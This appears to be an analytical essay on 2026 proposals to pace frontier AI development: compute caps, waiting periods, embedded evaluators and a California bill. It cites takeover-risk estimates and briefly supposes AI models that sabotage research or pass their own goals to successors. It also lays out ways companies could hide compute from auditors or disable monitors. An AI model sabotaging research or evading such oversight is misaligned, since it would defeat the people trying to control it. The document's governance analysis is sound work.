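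Both may be right, because political cover helps officials who already want to act but does little to persuade those who don't. Tim Fist, whose response Mowshowitz discusses, pointed out that the letter did not say what form an intervention should take or give evidence that would convince lawmakers. Fist suggested starting with government expertise, more transparency and better enforcement of chip export controls.

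### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic doing pretraining research, which directly makes models more capable. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Five days after the resignation, the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

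The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic may have been more informative than the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger is responsible for much of the company's alignment work, so he is better placed than an outsider to know whether it has an adequate plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

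When a researcher resigns, the company can hire a replacement, and the researcher loses access to the models and to the people making decisions. Coxon gave up that access and reached an enormous audience for a few days. Most people who resign over safety will get far less attention, so his case is a poor guide to what the next resignation would achieve. A safety researcher's resignation also has a downside that Coxon's did not, because the company loses someone who was trying to make its models safe.

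### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

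Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

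Only the step involving outside evaluators required Anthropic to act immediately. Limits on progress would need other companies to agree, and Amodei thought some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. The third step depended on foreign governments. Anthropic had therefore promised to let outsiders watch how it developed AI, but it had not promised to slow down.

The evaluators still matter to the pace of development because a company that later agrees to a limit must convince its rivals that it is complying, and a team already working in its offices could check. Amodei considered this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable.

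He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before models are released would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles without taking away either side's deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles but may struggle to catch a country that secretly exceeds a speed limit on AI research.

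The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation influenced the essay, but the reasons Amodei gave concerned events before the resignation. The July letter's influence is clearer, since Amodei used its title for his own plan and linked to it.

### Responses from rivals and governments

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed the idea of federal safety standards, but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Musk also agreed that AI development had to slow down. ABC News listed competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

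On 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed his own agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", commits the companies to several layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary.

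The accord adopted something like Amodei's first step but not his second. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and promised the same day not to stifle the technology. Basu summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

China matters most for the third step. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident. It would also give officials in both countries some practice at working together, and neither government would have to slow AI development to use it.

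### Would the leading companies gain?

Karpf pointed out that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If a rule makes it harder to train new models, a company that already has the best one could keep its customers for longer.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on which companies it covers. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and both normally gain one unit of capability a month. The table compares three ways of halving the pace.

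| Rule | Gap in capability | Time B needs to reach A's current level |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 units | 4 months |
| Both companies halve their pace immediately | 4 units | 8 months |
| Companies halve their pace only above A's starting level | Shrinks to 2 units | 4 months |
| A halves its pace alone | Disappears after 8 months | None, once B has caught up |

If everyone slows at once, A's lead, measured in time, doubles, which supports Karpf's suspicion. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, A has to slow down first, and B gains on it until both are above the limit. If A slows alone, it eventually loses its lead. A rule can also favour large companies by imposing fixed costs, since a small company may struggle to host a team of evaluators and answer their questions.

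Anthropic's conduct gives some support to both sides. Its draft bill had weak rules on evaluators, which would have suited a company that wanted to look responsible without accepting much control. But delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks put it at a disadvantage, because no competitor had to do the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay could use up half of its lead.

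Altman and Musk might also have welcomed a slowdown out of self-interest, because it would give their companies a chance to catch up with Anthropic. But self-interest cannot explain why Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading companies just before it sold shares to the public.

Amodei says Anthropic can persuade competitors to adopt better safety practices by succeeding commercially while following its own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that, whatever Amodei's motives, this strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which makes its competitors race as well. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the world gets little in return. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

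### What companies had changed by December

| Company | Change | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks in August | Direct but brief |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Delayed a release; development continued |
| OpenAI | Postponed its sale of shares to the public | Indirect, if it reduced pressure from investors |
| Anthropic | Gave METR employee-like access in October | None by itself, but could help verify a later limit |
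| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Direct but brief |
| Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones | Direct but probably small |
| All six signatories of the accord | Promised outside evaluators and board oversight | None required |

OpenAI's training pause came before Amodei's essay. Altman said the company would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may want fast growth as much as public shareholders do.

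The 14-day wait is experimental, and Amodei described it as a first step towards a speed limit. Its effect depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did. The work researchers do with the old model during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so the company loses only about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days. The rule usefully slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, but 14 days is too short to make much difference. The wait also gives safety staff two weeks to find problems before the company uses the model to help build its successor.

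Two companies had slowed some of their work, and six had promised more scrutiny. These changes fell short of the frontier-wide limit that the July letter was meant to make possible. It is unclear how much the employees influenced them, because the Hugging Face incident gave managers a strong reason to act anyway.

### Employee action compared with technical research

The company safety teams that Shah recommended in 2022 have no authority over a competitor, but their members can still reach the competitor's staff. The July letter did this with very little work. If each of the 1,224 signatories spent an hour on it, they used about 0.6 of a working year in total. Four organisers working for three months would add another full year. In the earlier hypothetical field of 1,000 equally productive researchers, the letter would make up for those 1.6 years of work if it raised the chance of a 12-month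 slowdown by 0.16 percentage points. The loss to safety research was probably smaller, because many signatories work on AI capabilities.

Support for the letter was also easy to see, because anyone could count the names and recognise the companies. The letter's effect is much harder to establish, and each signatory can claim very little credit for it. Publishing a useful method gives a safety researcher more to show a future employer than signing a letter does. Pressing managers in private may achieve more than signing, but it usually leaves no public record.

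Technical skill matters here mainly because it gets people jobs at AI companies. Signing a letter requires no technical skill, but people take the signatures seriously because the signatories train, test or study frontier models. Someone who takes a capabilities job only to gain this kind of influence would speed up AI development in the meantime.

Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their leverage over time. If people do all the research at a company and half of them walk out, the company loses half its research labour. Once AI systems do 80% of the work, the same walkout removes only 10%, unless the people who leave were doing something that the AI systems cannot do.

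## August to December 2026: proposals for slowing development in the United States

The July letter called for tools to pace AI development but did not describe any. Two groups published answers in August. The AI Futures Project proposed numerical limits that a regulator could enforce. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, mostly recommended preparation.

### The AI Futures Project's options

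The AI Futures Project spent most of a week on its list of proposals and called them tentative. The simplest is a pause in which all compute goes to serving customers. Companies could still generate training data for the restart during such a pause, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run the models.

The next option would let some development continue. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for capabilities. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% for safety research, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the rules were working.

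Alternatively, the government could limit which models do AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which the models doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it or pass their own goals on to their successors. Sceptics of self-improving AI might accept the rule because, if they are right, a nine-month-old model would be almost as useful for research as a new one.

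The most ambitious option is for the government to limit risk directly, by requiring each company to keep the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate that chance. A company that adopted safer methods could develop AI faster.

The group illustrates this with a takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of leading to an AI takeover. The ceiling reduces that chance to about 40%, which is the risk three companies would reach in about 17 months if each ran a 1% risk every month. If the slower takeoff lasted 30 months, the ceiling would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total risk at about 40%. Even that is far higher than the Federal Aviation Administration's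 limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In August, the group thought a well-run risk ceiling would be best. Fixed compute shares slow development mostly early in the takeoff, when models are weaker, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. The drawback of a risk ceiling is that risk estimates are judgements, so companies can pressure the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes. By 1 December, Lifland was arguing against this kind of pacing for the time being and in favour of compute caps.

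### IFP's case for preparing first

IFP examined the letter's claims before proposing anything. It found good evidence that AI was taking over more of AI research, including METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It found weaker evidence about how this would affect capabilities. Anthropic's benchmarks showed its latest models on a steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI saw no speedup in its own data as of August. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic came out in November, too late for IFP to consider.

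Under IFP's proposal for pacing AI development, the government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, safety research or strengthening society's defences. IFP says AI paced this way might still improve much faster than it does today.

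Of its 23 recommendations, these bear most directly on pace:

- Companies should publish information about how far they have automated AI research, and Congress should require transparency about how they manage the risks.
- CAISI should get at least $84 million a year and write guidelines for managing rapid improvement in capabilities.
- CAISI and industry should form a consortium to develop verification technology, test it on real hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.
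- The United States should use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.

None of these recommendations would slow a company down, and two others, on electricity supply and data centre construction, would help companies get more compute. IFP considers a longer American lead useful because it would give the government more time to manage the risks. Someone who thinks fully automated research is a year away could reasonably worry that the extra compute will arrive before the guidelines.

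The two groups agree on more than their tone suggests, since both would move compute to customers and safety research instead of leaving it idle. They disagree about when to begin. IFP wants near-term policies to have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless. A rule that 70% of compute must serve customers would not meet that standard, because companies would lose much of their research either way.

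### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published shortly before the August options, is the longer scheme behind them. Kokotajlo discussed it with Lawfare, whose host called it a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

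Plan A would also make all AI research public to make cheating easier to spot. The AI Futures Project does not recommend this for the United States alone, since it would give American methods to China. In Plan A, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. The August post proposes domestic rules first, in the hope that they will lead to an international agreement.

Monitoring a five-year pause would become more expensive over time if compute kept growing, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan models a game between two countries in which the follower starts six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. But after two years of compute growth, a secret project could let the follower catch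 up in less than six months, so inspectors would have to work harder to detect cheating in time.

In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much, while Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. The numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project, so they are not an independent forecast. The group recognises the problem. It expects a long slowdown to build up compute that could drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, and Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter this.

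### Larsen and Dean's compute cap

Thomas Larsen, one of the three who argued for buying time in 2022, now works on pacing at the AI Futures Project. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the idea of compute shares into a procedure. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute and let an auditor check the disclosures, then reduce the share that goes to capabilities.

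The procedure starts with a log of every job the company runs. An entry for a research job records who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any AI agents it started. For customer work, the log also records the model and whether the results feed into training.

Next, the company classifies the jobs, using AI systems for some and people for others. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, including experimenting with algorithms, filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Because a new chip can do much more in an hour than an old one, the company converts all hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours.

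The table shows an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

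Without the second row, the columns add up to 98% and 99%. The remainder is apparently customer work that feeds into training, which also counts towards capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen's website for the proposal, therefore gives the total for capabilities as 66% before and 20% after. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, so the company can earn more from its existing models.

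The example is plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

The company would publish the share of compute used by each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute really went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, but if only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

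Larsen and Dean want companies to put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement has more serious consequences. They expect this to make chief executives personally check the figures more carefully. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

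### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress they expect once AI improves itself) by a year. The AI Futures Project calculates delays like this with a simulation called the AI Futures Model, in which compute and labour produce better algorithms and the resulting AI systems take over more of the labour.

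Simple arithmetic suggests a delay of about a year. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, reducing the capabilities share from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for that work by a factor of 4.4, and growth makes up for this in about 13 months. After that, the company has more compute for capabilities than it had before the cap, but it remains about 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If compute doubled every year instead, the delay would be about 26 months.

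The delay in capabilities is shorter than the delay in compute, because the company keeps the models and algorithms it already has. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on the square root of the compute used for capabilities:

pace = research productivity of the current model × √(capabilities share × total compute)

The cap therefore cuts the pace to 48% of what it would have been, not 23%. If the remaining takeoff would have lasted 18 months at full speed, the cap adds about nine months. If it would have lasted only six months, the cap adds about five. These estimates depend on how fast compute grows, how much research relies on it, how large the initial capabilities share was and how early the cap starts.

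METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model and found the original's conclusions fairly robust. It identified two main uncertainties in forecasts of when AI research will be automated: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how much more of that research AI can do as its effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows. Both also affect how much time a cap would gain.

The same kind of modelling suggests that the measures Anthropic announced in November would have only a modest effect. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock, two outsiders, ran the AI Futures Model on both waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that the gain is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly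 worse.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to Lifland's two milestones | Lifland |
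| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The estimates for the waiting period are broadly similar, but they come from the same model, so any error in it could affect all of them.

Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI helping with alignment research. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which would give him reason to value the cap more than its designers do. But Lifland reports that he and Amodei disagree about caps. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities before safety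 and security have caught up.

### Mixed research and hidden compute

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed making companies publish research that serves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean instead count all such research as capabilities work. This makes cheating harder but penalises some valuable research. For example, a team that wants to train a more honest model may have to compete for the capped 15% with teams that want a more powerful one. Companies could move their safety staff towards work that clearly has no commercial use, whether or not it is the most important.

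Gan asks whether compute for safety should come from capabilities research at all. In the main example, moving compute from customers to safety research early in the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing capabilities. Slowing capabilities as well, with the same loss to customers, lowers that chance by less than one further percentage point. This result assumes that companies can give all their research compute to customers once the takeoff is over, so customers lose a lot from delay. When capabilities research uses more than about 64% of total compute, however, taking extra safety compute from it means a smaller loss to customers than taking it from them directly. Larsen and Dean's invented company uses 66%, so Gan's model would support taking the compute from capabilities research in that case.

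A company can also cheat with compute that the auditor does not know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every pacing rule has this weakness. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor has to know that no chip in the company is running the new model for research. A rule that requires monitoring has the same problem, since the company could turn off the monitors on hidden chips. Lifland therefore wants companies to set up audited disclosures whichever limit they later adopt.

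The work could also move to an outside firm, which might use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back. The log would show the firm as an ordinary customer. The August proposal would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers do. The auditor would have more trouble with customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts, because their log entries would contain no text to check.

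Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would fail if companies were under pressure to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. By Gan's square-root rule, it would advance about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. That would weaken the cap but not defeat it, although no auditor has yet tested the 6% figure against a company that was trying to cheat.

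Leicht, who had warned against a mass movement, says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He also expects that politicians will soon want to slow AI. If no workable method is ready, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two.

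### Better algorithms and foreign rivals

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies what a given amount of compute can achieve by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a 4.4-fold cut in about 14 months, even if total compute stayed the same. But researchers need compute to find those algorithms, and a cap on capabilities work covers their experiments, their AI assistants and the final training run.

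Lifland considers this the main advantage of a cap over delaying training runs. Delaying only the runs lets researchers build up unused improvements, which someone could steal before the next run begins. This is why a six-week delay in pretraining gains only days in the group's model.

Hubinger, at Anthropic, prefers to stop companies from using their newest models internally. In reply, elifland and romeo judged caps on AI R&D compute about as good or slightly better, but said they might change their minds (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). A cap slows research immediately, while restricting which models may do the research has more effect later, once AI does most of the research. Politics aside, they would use both.

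Foreign competitors would face neither limit. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, even though the raw American lead is only four to eight months, because Chinese progress would slow too. Avi Parrack of Forethought thinks the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts that advantage at about nine to one between the two countries and 3.5 to one between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast.

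A 15% cap would use up that advantage. If the Chinese company put 66% of its compute into capabilities, the American one would need about 19% of its own to match it, so at 15% it would have about a fifth less capabilities compute than its rival. The American company would still start out ahead, and its lead would shrink more slowly than if it had stopped. Parrack also suggests that companies might lose little by slowing down because accidents already cause delays, such as OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release. Time spent protecting models could also make the lead last longer, since it is worth little if China can steal the models overnight.

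The timing of a slowdown could also affect the danger from abroad. In a simulation with a racing foreign rival, Gan found that a risk ceiling and a limit on the age of research models both made the leader safer but increased the risk to the world. These rules slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up. Minimum compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff. The AI Futures Project considered this a weakness in August, but it may be an advantage when a rival is close behind.

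### From a proposal to a bill

The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the government could require pacing almost immediately. A commenter on its post objected that no existing law mentions compute shares or limits on training, and that passing a new one would take longer than the group's forecasts allow. The group had acknowledged that some options might need Congress. Companies could also act voluntarily, and Larsen and Dean hope that a company able to prove it is slowing down would pressure the others.

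No frontier company appears to publish audited disclosures of this kind yet. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, but that suggestion sets no limit that anyone can check. Among measures already in force, Anthropic's 14-day wait is the closest to any of the August options.

On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in California with a compute cap and a waiting period. From 1 April 2027, it would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They think it might gain a year, but call that quite optimistic.

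They also found several gaps. The waiting period does not cover models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model below that threshold may already be better than a larger one from several months ago. Each developer could choose how to measure its compute, so a developer with many kinds of chips could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. The cap would start 18 months before independent verification of the reports, so during that time the state would depend on each company's own figures, a weakness that Larsen and Dean designed the audits to remove.

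### Rule design compared with technical research

Each part of the scheme needs a different kind of technical knowledge, and people could test most of it before any law exists.

| Part of the scheme | Useful background | A test that needs no law |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Running large computing clusters | Start an undeclared job and see whether the log records it |
| Classification | Frontier model research | Give two teams the same jobs and compare their labels |
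| Converting chip hours | Hardware performance | Run the same work on different chips |
| Auditing | Computer security | Hire a team to hide compute from the auditor |
| Choosing the cap | Modelling AI progress | Check the model's predictions against past changes in compute |

These tests need only one willing company. The AI Futures Project recommends trial runs for the same reason, starting with a safety minimum of 5–20%. A failed trial would also be useful because lawmakers would learn which rules they could not enforce.

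Outsiders can inspect a design like this about as easily as an alignment paper. Gould and Bostock published their calculation two days after Amodei proposed the longer waiting period, and Lifland and colleagues analysed the California bill a day after Becker introduced it. Credit is also easier to assign than for a private briefing, because people can trace a cap in a bill to its source.

A compute cap slows development only if companies adopt it, and a cap at one company may mostly help its rivals, whereas a new alignment method can make a model safer as soon as one company uses it. But designing a proposal takes little time. Two people who spend three months on one give up six researcher-months of other work. In the hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, the proposal would make up for that if it raised the chance of a 12-month slowdown by 0.05 percentage points. Further designs would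 add less, unless they solved a problem that existing ones leave open, such as how to find hidden compute.
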